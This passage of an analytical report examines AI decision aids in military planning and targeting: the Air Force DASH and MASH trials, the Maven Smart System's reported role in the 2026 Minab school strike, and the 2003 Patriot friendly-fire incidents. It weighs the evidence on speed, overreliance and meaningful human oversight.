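In DASH 3, people and AI tools produced whole courses of action. The AI tools took less than a minute, and evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports these figures and quotes Ohlund as saying that the machines were "up to 90% faster".

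Going from 19 minutes to less than one is a reduction of about 95% or more, while a 90% reduction would leave almost two minutes. The published claim therefore seems to understate the speed gain slightly.

The comparison of quality is more favorable to the AI tools, because it sets the best of seven teams' tools against typical human results. If the seven tools' scores had been spread evenly from 40% to 97%, the average would have been about 69%, which is still well above 48% but much less striking. The results for the other six would show whether the Air Force can expect this quality from AI planning tools in general or only from one.

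Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had also deliberately taken crews outside their normal training and put them under stress. The crews had an hour to solve problems involving ships, satellites and jamming as well as aircraft. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had received about 20 pages of briefing material, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools retained it all.

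This is a realistic advantage, since crews in a war would also meet unfamiliar problems. But the company with the 97% score had prepared the material by hand, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. The time of under a minute doesn't include this work, which somebody would have to repeat when the facts changed. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

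The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield manually. A plan could therefore pass and still send the wrong weapon into cloud, so the 97% is not evidence that the developers had solved the weather problem from DASH 2.

### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force linked all three decisions in a larger trial called MASH. One tool suggested actions, another found weapons for each action, and a third added the support each weapon needed. The tools came from different companies. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking the week before, and that with the tool they completed five or six (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*).

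That is about ten minutes per tasking. The figure is one officer's estimate, and the team had an extra week's practice, but it is useful because it seems to include the people's work as well as the software's. If the software needed only about a minute, as in DASH 3, people probably accounted for most of the remaining time. The five- to sixfold gain is close to the sevenfold gain for crews in DASH 1 and far below the gains reported for software alone.

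Linking the tools lets errors accumulate and makes them harder to catch. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and they err independently, about 91% of the final plans will be error-free. That falls to 73% if each tool is right 90% of the time. A battle manager who sees only the finished plan may not notice a mistake in the initial choice of action, so linking removes some of the protection that Cropsey sees in narrow tasks.

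In July 2026 Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that the analysis of MASH was still under way and early trends resembled the previous results. The Air Force held another DASH trial that month. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that crews and developers could see measurements of each run as it happened, but gives no figures for speed or accuracy. Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The share of viable plans will matter less for such problems, because several plans may be viable and the difficulty is choosing between them.

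### How long it takes to read 300 plans

The 6,000 solutions in DASH 2 come to about 300 per problem. If a battle manager spends ten seconds on each, reading them takes

300 × 10 seconds = 3,000 seconds = 50 minutes

That is about three times as long as people took to write their own plans. Reading every solution from an hour of one tool's work would take almost 17 hours. A battle manager with 20 problems in an hour has three minutes for each, enough to read 18 plans.

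Faster software can't fix this. Suppose a crew takes 16 minutes to plan unaided and two minutes to choose from a short list of plans. If software generates the list in eight seconds, the whole process is about 7.5 times faster than planning unaided, and cutting those eight seconds to zero would only make it eight times faster.

The later plans on a long list also add little. If each plan's score were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the best of n plans would score 100 × n ÷ (n + 1) on average.

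| Plans read | Average score of the best | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | 30 seconds |
| 10 | 91 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 30 | 97 | 5 minutes |
| 300 | 99.7 | 50 minutes |

The last 290 plans add about nine points and more than 48 minutes of reading time. Real plans are unlikely to be independent, because many will be small variations on the same idea, so the gain may be even smaller. The table also assumes that a reader can recognise the best plan after ten seconds, which the infrared example makes doubtful.

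A long list is still useful if software, not a person, goes through it. A rare problem may have only one good answer, and 300 attempts are more likely to include it than three. Whether that answer reaches a person then depends on how the software shortens the list.

### Ways to shorten the list

The DASH 2 tools ranked their recommendations according to the situation and the commander's intent, a statement of what the commander wants to achieve. To do this, software has to turn the intent into numbers, such as how many minutes of delay count as much as putting one aircraft at risk. The ranked list doesn't show these numbers or how far the top plan scored above the next.

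Ranking can also concentrate errors at the top. Suppose infrared-guided weapons are the quickest to use and the software ignores cloud. It may then rank all the infrared plans above the others. Even if only 30% of the full list is unsound, all of the top ten could be, and a battle manager who reads only those ten would find no working alternative. The more plans the software generates, the more likely it is that one will look excellent because of something the developers left out.

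Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, objects more broadly to relying on numerical measures. He cites Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War, and the "body count" of enemy dead. A planning tool that ranks strikes by targets destroyed could repeat that mistake.

Another approach is to show a few plans that differ in kind, which would make good use of AI's breadth. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance plane, although a satellite might do the job without putting the plane in danger. Showing him one plane and one satellite, instead of ten planes, would help him notice that. However, somebody has to define what counts as a different kind of plan, and three apparently different plans may all depend on the same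 tanker. Showing only the best plan of each kind may also leave out a second plan of the same kind that is better than the rest of the list.

A third option is to state each plan's risks, as Ohlund wanted the DASH 3 tools to do. The invented display below combines this with plans that differ in kind.

| Plan | Ready in | Main risk | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike the radar with an infrared-guided weapon | 20 minutes | Ground fire | Cloud over the target |
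| Strike it with a ship's cruise missile | 35 minutes | Few missiles left for later | Civilian traffic nearby |
| Jam it | 5 minutes | It works again when the jamming stops | Effect on friendly radios |

A battle manager can read this in well under a minute, and the last column shows what to check in the time left. But the software can list cloud as unchecked only if its developers realised that cloud matters. If they did, they could also have it reject plans that rely on infrared whenever the forecast is cloudy. Battle managers could also set limits before the software starts, such as "no crewed aircraft within range of that battery". Setting these limits would take only seconds and apply some of their judgement to all 300 plans at once.

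### What the published results leave out

The Air Force's accounts of the trials don't report how long people took to choose among the AI-generated plans, or how often they noticed the unsound ones. Researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2, so some of this information may exist. The accounts also omit how many crews took part, how much their results varied, and whether the people judging the plans knew which ones came from AI.

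Spotting more of the bad plans could greatly reduce how often people choose one. Suppose that 30% of the plans are unsound, and that a battle manager picks at random from those that seem sound. If the battle manager spots 60% of the bad plans and rejects no good ones, about 15% of the chosen plans will be unsound. If overreliance cuts the share spotted to 20%, about 26% will be. With a tool that is right 97% of the time, a battle manager who spots only 20% of the bad plans would still choose an unsound one only about 2% of the time. So careful checking matters most for mediocre tools, but the quality figure the Air Force has published is for its best one.

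In Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who leads the laboratory's part in the trials, says she expects people and machines together to outperform either alone. The DASH 3 figures don't establish this, because they only compare machines with people. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments gives some reason to doubt it, because adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI alone outperformed the person. A direct test would give the same problems to crews alone, crews with AI, and software alone, with the software's top-ranked plan taken as its answer. The AI's list of plans would include a few known to be bad.

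### The organisers' case and NATO-linked doubts

The organisers mainly argue that crews need help now, because they face more information than they can absorb and must use weapons from other services that they haven't trained with. Frost accepts that the tools are imperfect, but reports that battle managers found them better than their current methods and would like to have them right away. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began DASH 3 as a sceptic, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A flawed draft can save time, provided that the user knows which parts to fix.

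The Army's experience has been more mixed. Bell, speaking for a brigade that used AI tools, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the tools had not been helpful for producing courses of action. They did help the brigade send out a warning order, which tells its units to start preparing, in less than half an hour. The staff spent the time saved on war-gaming, which means playing out a plan against the enemy's likely responses. Bell also thought AI could help test plans in advance. That would address the new bottleneck, since a staff that already has 300 plans needs help testing them more than it needs new ones.

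In *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026) advise commanders to use AI to support human decisions, not replace them. They wrote the handbook for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a military centre linked to NATO. They accept that AI can speed up decisions and reduce workload, but they are concerned about biased data, systems whose workings users can't see, and automation bias, which could lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation. JAPCC recommends safeguards that include human-in-the-loop oversight and rigorous validation.

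In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Kunertova (2026) similarly argues that military AI creates more room for human error and miscalculation. These warnings are general, but they fit the DASH trials well. A tool trained on past operations may favour familiar plans, and a hurried battle manager has good reason to accept the first plan on a long ranked list.

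Validation is the more practical of the two safeguards for a battle manager with three minutes per problem, because testers can do it before the battle. Human oversight is harder to provide. The Air Force says a person will always make the final decision, but a person who sees ten plans has no say over the 290 that the software removed. The handbook still holds human commanders, not AI systems, accountable for complying with the laws of war, so they should at least be able to find out which kinds of plan the software discarded, and why.

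## The Maven targeting system and the strike on the Minab school

The Air Force's trials used simulated battles. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the United States used a decision aid called the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On the first morning, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 100 children. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry said several groups of people had reviewed the target before the strike.

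### From a yellow box to a strike order

Maven shows data from many sources on a single map. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Its main developer is the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, pieces together how the system works from Palantir's documents, public demonstrations and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

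Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version of Maven in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. Drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents can all contain information about a target. Analysts used to consult them in separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven day to day, said that people spent 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it.

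In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a detection becomes a strike in four steps.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draws a yellow box around a possible target in an image | Confirms or corrects the label |
| Nomination | Moves the detection into a workflow for commanders to consider | Selects it as a target |
| Choice of weapon | Proposes and ranks options, with time to strike, distance and fuel | Picks one |
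| Strike | Shows the effects through sensor feeds | Gives the order |

A person can therefore stop the process at any step, although the software is involved in all of them. Targets that planners choose in advance go through a longer review. The New Indian Express, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, lists the people involved in that review as intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (who prepare targets for attack), lawyers and commanders.

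Maven also uses language models, and during the Iran war it used Anthropic's Claude. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can ask the combined system for a list of radar stations or senior enemy commanders, for example, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Accounts differ on how much of this Claude does. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites sources who said that AI tools such as Claude had flagged potential targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents, and The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not create targets itself. The difference matters for oversight because a user can compare a summary with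 the original document but can't easily see what a ranked list leaves out.

### How long a person has for each target

In Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the “Kill Chain”*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, says that AI tools can cut processes from hours or even days to seconds, and that people will always make the final decisions. The piece gives no figure for how long those decisions take.

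The best-known staffing figure comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS quotes this comparison, which goes back to *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a report by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco also reported the corps's goal, which was to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. With 20 people, each decision would get

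20 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 = 72 seconds

of one person's time. If two people had to agree on every target, they would have 36 seconds each. The 1,000 decisions were an ambition, however, and the 20 people don't include everyone who collected the data, maintained the databases or trained the models.

Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that she saw an unclassified demonstration at the same corps in about 2023. In a Bloomberg article the next year, she reported that one targeter could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. He described agreeing with the software as "Accept. Accept. Accept." We can't tell from his speed alone how many wrong targets he accepted. His description sounds like approval fatigue, but 45 seconds may be plenty of time to confirm that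 the object in a yellow box is a tank.

It is much less adequate for finding out what goes on inside a building, and the Minab target was a building on a list. Albergotti's sources said planners would have selected the site in advance, and the military's AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Reviewers therefore had more time than in the exercises, but still not much. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days.

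If this meant three days, 20 people working 12 hours a day would have 720 hours in total, or about 43 minutes per target. If five groups of reviewers shared that time equally, each would have less than nine minutes per target. The Pentagon has not published the real staffing, so these figures are only illustrative. They suggest that reviewers may have had time to look at a map and a recent image, but too little to reconstruct the history of every site.

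The pace continued after the first day. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Another official said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, so at least half of its September users had started that year.

### The strike on 28 February 2026

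The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Washington Post (2026) dates the separation to 2015. A playground and sports markings also became visible years before the strike. The school had a colourful website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Reuters also found it in Iranian business listings.

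In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, MIDB, so commanders never received the note, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its listing as a naval facility.

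The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault at the start of the war, and negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before it, so analysts had less time to check targets. They updated information on mobile and more dangerous sites first and did not get to every fixed site. According to a CNN report summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), much of the intelligence behind the first targets was more than ten years old.

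The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to look for risks to civilians. Officials told Bloomberg that CENTCOM's team had fallen from ten people to one, and that nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. About 200 people across the military had once done this work, and former staff told ProPublica that the administration had eliminated around 90% of that work. CENTCOM later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign.

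American and Israeli strikes began at 9.45 am, Iranian time. At about 10, staff at the school started calling parents to collect their children, a Minab resident told Amnesty International (2026). The provincial governor said that the school was hit at 10.45. Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck it. Satellite images taken afterwards show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that includes the school.

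Death counts vary. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian harm in war, includes an adjacent pharmacy in its assessment. The highest figures come from Iran. Human Rights Watch (2026) repeats one that Iranian authorities gave The New York Times. Bloomberg's figure, which Hindustan Times reports, covers only children.

| Source of the count | People killed |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media | At least 168 children and 14 teachers |
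| Iranian authorities, cited by Human Rights Watch | At least 175 |
| Airwars | At least 157, most of them children (and at least 95 wounded) |
| Amnesty International | 156, including 120 children |
| Bloomberg | 123 children |

### Public evidence and anonymous officials

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry when Bloomberg described the findings. Anyone can compare the satellite images, but most of what reporters know about how the school got onto the target list comes from anonymous sources.

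| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The school was visibly separate from the base by 2016 | Satellite images |
| US forces hit it by mistake, using outdated data | Officials describing preliminary findings to several news organisations |
| An analyst recorded the change in a separate system | Accounts from Bloomberg, the Los Angeles Times and CNN |
| Commanders set aside warnings about old data | Three people who spoke to CNN |
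| Some staff expected Maven to notice old data | Officials who spoke to Bloomberg |
| Maven itself proposed the school as a target | No clear public evidence |

These accounts may be less independent than they look. The Los Angeles Times story is probably a reprint of a Bloomberg article, because it includes a reply that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs both databases, gave to Bloomberg. CNN's sources also support the point about the analyst's note, but they could be some of the same people.

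The government's own statements add little. More than 120 days after the strike, it had neither directly accepted the blame nor released any formal findings, the Associated Press (2026) reported. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a report in April, but CENTCOM had not released it. Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July nobody had ordered the separate review that normally follows such a strike, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented. A US official replied that the independent inquiry replaced the usual review, and that the inquiry was taking longer because the failures went back years. President Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible" but doubted that any report could be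 conclusive.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike in the city of Lamerd. The finding is not binding.

### Old records, trust in the software and pressure for speed

Albergotti argued within three weeks of the strike that people were to blame. In his account, analysts missed changes in the satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Reviewers would have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new images with old ones. Much of this account describes normal procedure, because his sources knew only parts of the campaign. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought new technology was an unlikely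 cause.

Some experienced targeters are harsher. Wes Bryant, formerly a Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that targeters commonly rely on outdated imagery, but that imagery is only the start of the work. He called the strike a failure of fundamental targeting doctrine. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for not verifying its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

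This explanation has the best evidence, because the outdated record appears in almost every account and the wall is clearly visible. It doesn't explain why so many reviewers left the record unchanged.

Overreliance on AI may have contributed to the mistake. Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff depended too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the mistake. If both accounts are right, some staff were relying on Maven for a check it had not been set up to do.

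In most of the laboratory experiments, people overrelied by accepting a wrong recommendation shown to them. In the Minab case, people may have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound. This mistake is harder to catch because the screen shows nothing to disagree with. Even a line such as "Age of records: not checked" would have corrected it. The evidence that it happened is thin, because it comes from officials' descriptions of an unpublished inquiry, with no indication of how many people made this assumption or whether any of them handled the school.

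CNN's sources held the commanders more responsible. The Pentagon's target-development platform already included warnings that old records needed checking, but senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. One source told CNN that the information was "obviously old."

This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account, in which confidence in the site's military status stayed high throughout the review. Both could be true if commanders saw general warnings about the age of the data while reviewers saw a high-confidence label on this particular site. British analysts are supposed to lower their confidence when the basis for a judgement is weak, as an old record often is. In Minab, the age of the record does not seem to have lowered confidence in it.

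The explanations are compatible, but they point to different remedies. Connecting the analyst's tool to the target database would probably have prevented the strike with or without Maven. More time would probably have prevented it too, if somebody had used the time to look at a current image. Better warnings in Maven would have helped only if commanders had been willing to act on them.

Maven may also have contributed without making an error. CSIS says striking 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what had been possible before, and a list of 100 would have been much easier to check. CSIS also says Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rates to support this. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven's AI targeting has reduced harm or improved accuracy. A rise in deaths doesn't prove AI caused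 it, because the number and type of strikes change from one war to the next. To settle the matter, the Pentagon would have to publish how often strikes hit the wrong target with and without Maven.

### Which warnings could have helped

Like most alerts about rare events, the warnings that commanders set aside may have done little to show which targets were mistakes. If much of the intelligence was more than ten years old, an alert about old data would have appeared on much of the target list, and it would have looked the same for a school as for a working naval base.

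The table below uses invented numbers to compare three possible checks on a list of 1,000 targets. Five of the targets have become civilian sites. A person needs 30 minutes to investigate each flagged target, and 20 people share the work.

| Check | Targets flagged | Civilian sites among them | Time for 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record is more than five years old | 600 | 5 | 15 hours |
| Another record disagrees about the site | 24 | 4 | 36 minutes |
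| Fixed site in a built-up area with an old record | 100 | 5 | 2 hours 30 minutes |

The age alert flags every civilian site, but fewer than one in 100 of its flags is correct, and investigating them all takes more than a working day. A commander in a hurry would be tempted to dismiss the alert. The alert for conflicting records misses one civilian site, but one in six of its flags is correct, and staff can investigate them all in under an hour.

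Reading the age of a record takes only a second or two, but the designer has to choose which date to show. The date when somebody last confirmed what the building was for is more useful than the date of the image. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. That would date it to about 2019, three years after the fence was visible. So the image may have been recent enough to show that the school was separate, while the label "naval facility" was older. In that case, showing only the image's date would have made the label look more current than it was.

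A check for conflicting records takes no staff time until it finds a conflict. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. The school's website and business listing suggest that this could have worked in Minab. But public maps contain errors, and an enemy who knew about the check could list a fake school at a missile base. The software should therefore send conflicts to a person to investigate instead of removing targets automatically.

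The third check would require a fresh look at certain sites before anyone could approve a strike on them. The military already has software that compares satellite images for changes, but Albergotti reports that reviewers normally request a comparison after noticing something odd. Running the software on every fixed site first would use computer time instead of analysts' time, and people could then concentrate on the sites that had changed.

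The greater drawback is delay. Buildings can't move, so a commander could strike the other 900 targets and hold these 100 until somebody had checked them. But the first strikes would end the surprise, and the people and equipment inside could then leave. A few hours' delay may matter a lot for a missile store and very little for an ordinary office.

Palantir has reportedly built tools of this kind since the strike. A source told Bloomberg that the tools re-examine the intelligence behind a target, check for anything that would disqualify the target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Some CENTCOM staff had thought the software already did this. The tools can only search records they have access to, so they would have missed the analyst's 2019 note unless somebody had also connected the system that held it. Users could also come to rely too heavily on the software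 again if they trust the new tools to find every problem. The Pentagon could test for this by planting known civilian sites in a practice target list and counting how many the software and its users each catch.

### Whether approval at the end comes too late

By the time a commander approves a strike, other people and software have already decided what the site is, put it on a list and matched it with a weapon. The commander can refuse but needs a reason, and in Minab that reason was in a system the commander couldn't see. Critics therefore want people to exercise more judgement earlier in the process. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions.

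Two early decisions are how old a record may be before somebody must confirm it and how long the target list should be. Whoever orders 1,000 targets in three days has in effect decided how many minutes staff can spend on each one, and no approval screen can give them more time later. A commander could instead calculate how many targets the available staff can handle, given how many minutes a proper check takes.

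The automatic map check and Palantir's new tools both move scrutiny to before the final approval, and making "target vetting" compulsory would do the same. Vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, and it is optional under current US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether CENTCOM vetted the Iran targets. Compulsory vetting would at least remove that doubt, though it would delay some sound strikes.

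The Minab case is also a good argument against relying on early judgement. A person classified the site as military years before the war, probably correctly at the time, and the classification remained after it had stopped being true. The last person in the chain can have newer information than anyone before them. Concentrating human judgement at the start and reducing the final check to a formality would make errors like this one more likely.

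Early judgement is also of limited use against a mobile missile launcher, which may appear and disappear within minutes. Commanders can set general rules for such targets in advance, but someone still has to decide about each vehicle. More checks would require more trained people, whom Shanahan already found scarce in 2017. Adding reviewers can also make each one feel less responsible. The Minab target reportedly passed through several groups, and each may have assumed that an earlier one had confirmed the basic facts.

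An expiry date on early judgements would solve part of this problem. If a site's classification lapsed after a few years, the software could exclude the site from its nominations until somebody confirmed the classification again. The commander would still make the final decision, but would have a recent confirmation to base it on. Analysts could do most of this work in peacetime, when a half-hour check delays nothing. But a rushed command could extend all the dates at once, much as commanders reportedly set aside the warnings about old data.

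### Directive 3000.09 and the debate in Congress

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department last reissued in January 2023. It requires weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once active, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Most of these weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

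The directive governs weapon systems, and on an ordinary reading a planning platform like Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve, is not one. The directive can cover a decision aid that forms part of a weapon, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions functions that point out possible targets to an operator or rank them. It sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on the age of the data. If people chose and approved the Minab target, as officials say, the strike could have fully complied with the directive.

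The law still requires the US military to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, whatever tools it uses, as Human Rights Watch points out. But Lyngaas reports that the law places no explicit limits on where AI can be used in targeting, apart from making commanders responsible for their decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. That may well be true of Minab, but it doesn't address whether those humans had the information to decide well.

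House Democrats asked in March whether a person had verified the target, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). In April, a group of Democratic senators asked whether officials had used AI to develop the target. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) noted in July that senators were taking steps to regulate and restrict military AI, but argued that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians. The AI labels proposed in the Senate intelligence bill would not show how old the underlying data was.

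The September hearing took place before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that cannot pass legislation. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), explicitly included decision-support systems along with autonomous weapons, and raised the concern that people were losing meaningful control over life-and-death decisions. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was better suited to criticism than to finding out what happened in Minab.

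In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out in *Questions for Congress* what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm. For Minab, the most useful answers would cover what the reviewers saw on their screens, how long each spent on the school, and whether any of them could have opened the analyst's note.

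## Decisions that allow only seconds: Patriot missiles and automatic ground-collision avoidance

A commander can postpone a strike on a building while somebody checks what is inside, but an incoming missile or a jet diving at a hillside leaves only seconds to act. For both dangers, engineers have built systems that can act by themselves but that a person can stop. Automatic ground-collision avoidance on American fighter jets has saved at least 13 pilots. Soldiers using the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three aircrew.

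### Patriot's two modes

Patriot combines radars, computers and missile launchers to shoot down aircraft and missiles. The computers classify whatever the radar detects and show the crew the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. What the crew can do next depends on the system's mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

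In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and an object is much easier to misidentify. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it.

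The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complex for a person to approve each step. After the war, the Army came to rely on automatic mode.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, while a Patriot crew watched for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming directly at them. They sent the object an electronic "friend or foe" (IFF) query and got no answer. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men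 in the Tornado.

Several safeguards had already failed.

| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Classification software | Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and were broad enough to include a descending Tornado |
| Encrypted IFF | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit may not have displayed |
| Unencrypted IFF | The battery had not loaded the codes |
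| Link to headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| Flight route | The planners had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were |

The crew had about one minute according to the British inquiry, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The two figures may start from different moments. The difference matters because a minute might be enough to radio the neighbouring battery, but ten seconds would not be.

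The inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and engage early. Although this crew could have held fire, everything they could see supported firing.

It is not entirely clear which mode the battery was in. In the British account, the crew launched the missile, which sounds deliberate, but Hawley traces both 2003 shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode.

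### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had units keep the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April a Patriot radar picked up electromagnetic interference, and the software reported it as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to his aircraft carrier and died instantly, according to The Register (2004).

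Commanders had added a human check, but its control had a misleading label: "ready" meant "fire." The director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An on-screen warning such as "Readying a launcher will fire at this track now" would have taken a second or two to read.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, since the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

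### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected during 30 days of war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every such missile. With about 60 Patriot units, the radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

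IFF was a poor way to tell friends from enemies in these conditions. The Patriot software treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, but the board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly. Suppose that only 1% of friendly flights failed to reply. There would then be 410 silent friendly flights and nine silent missiles:

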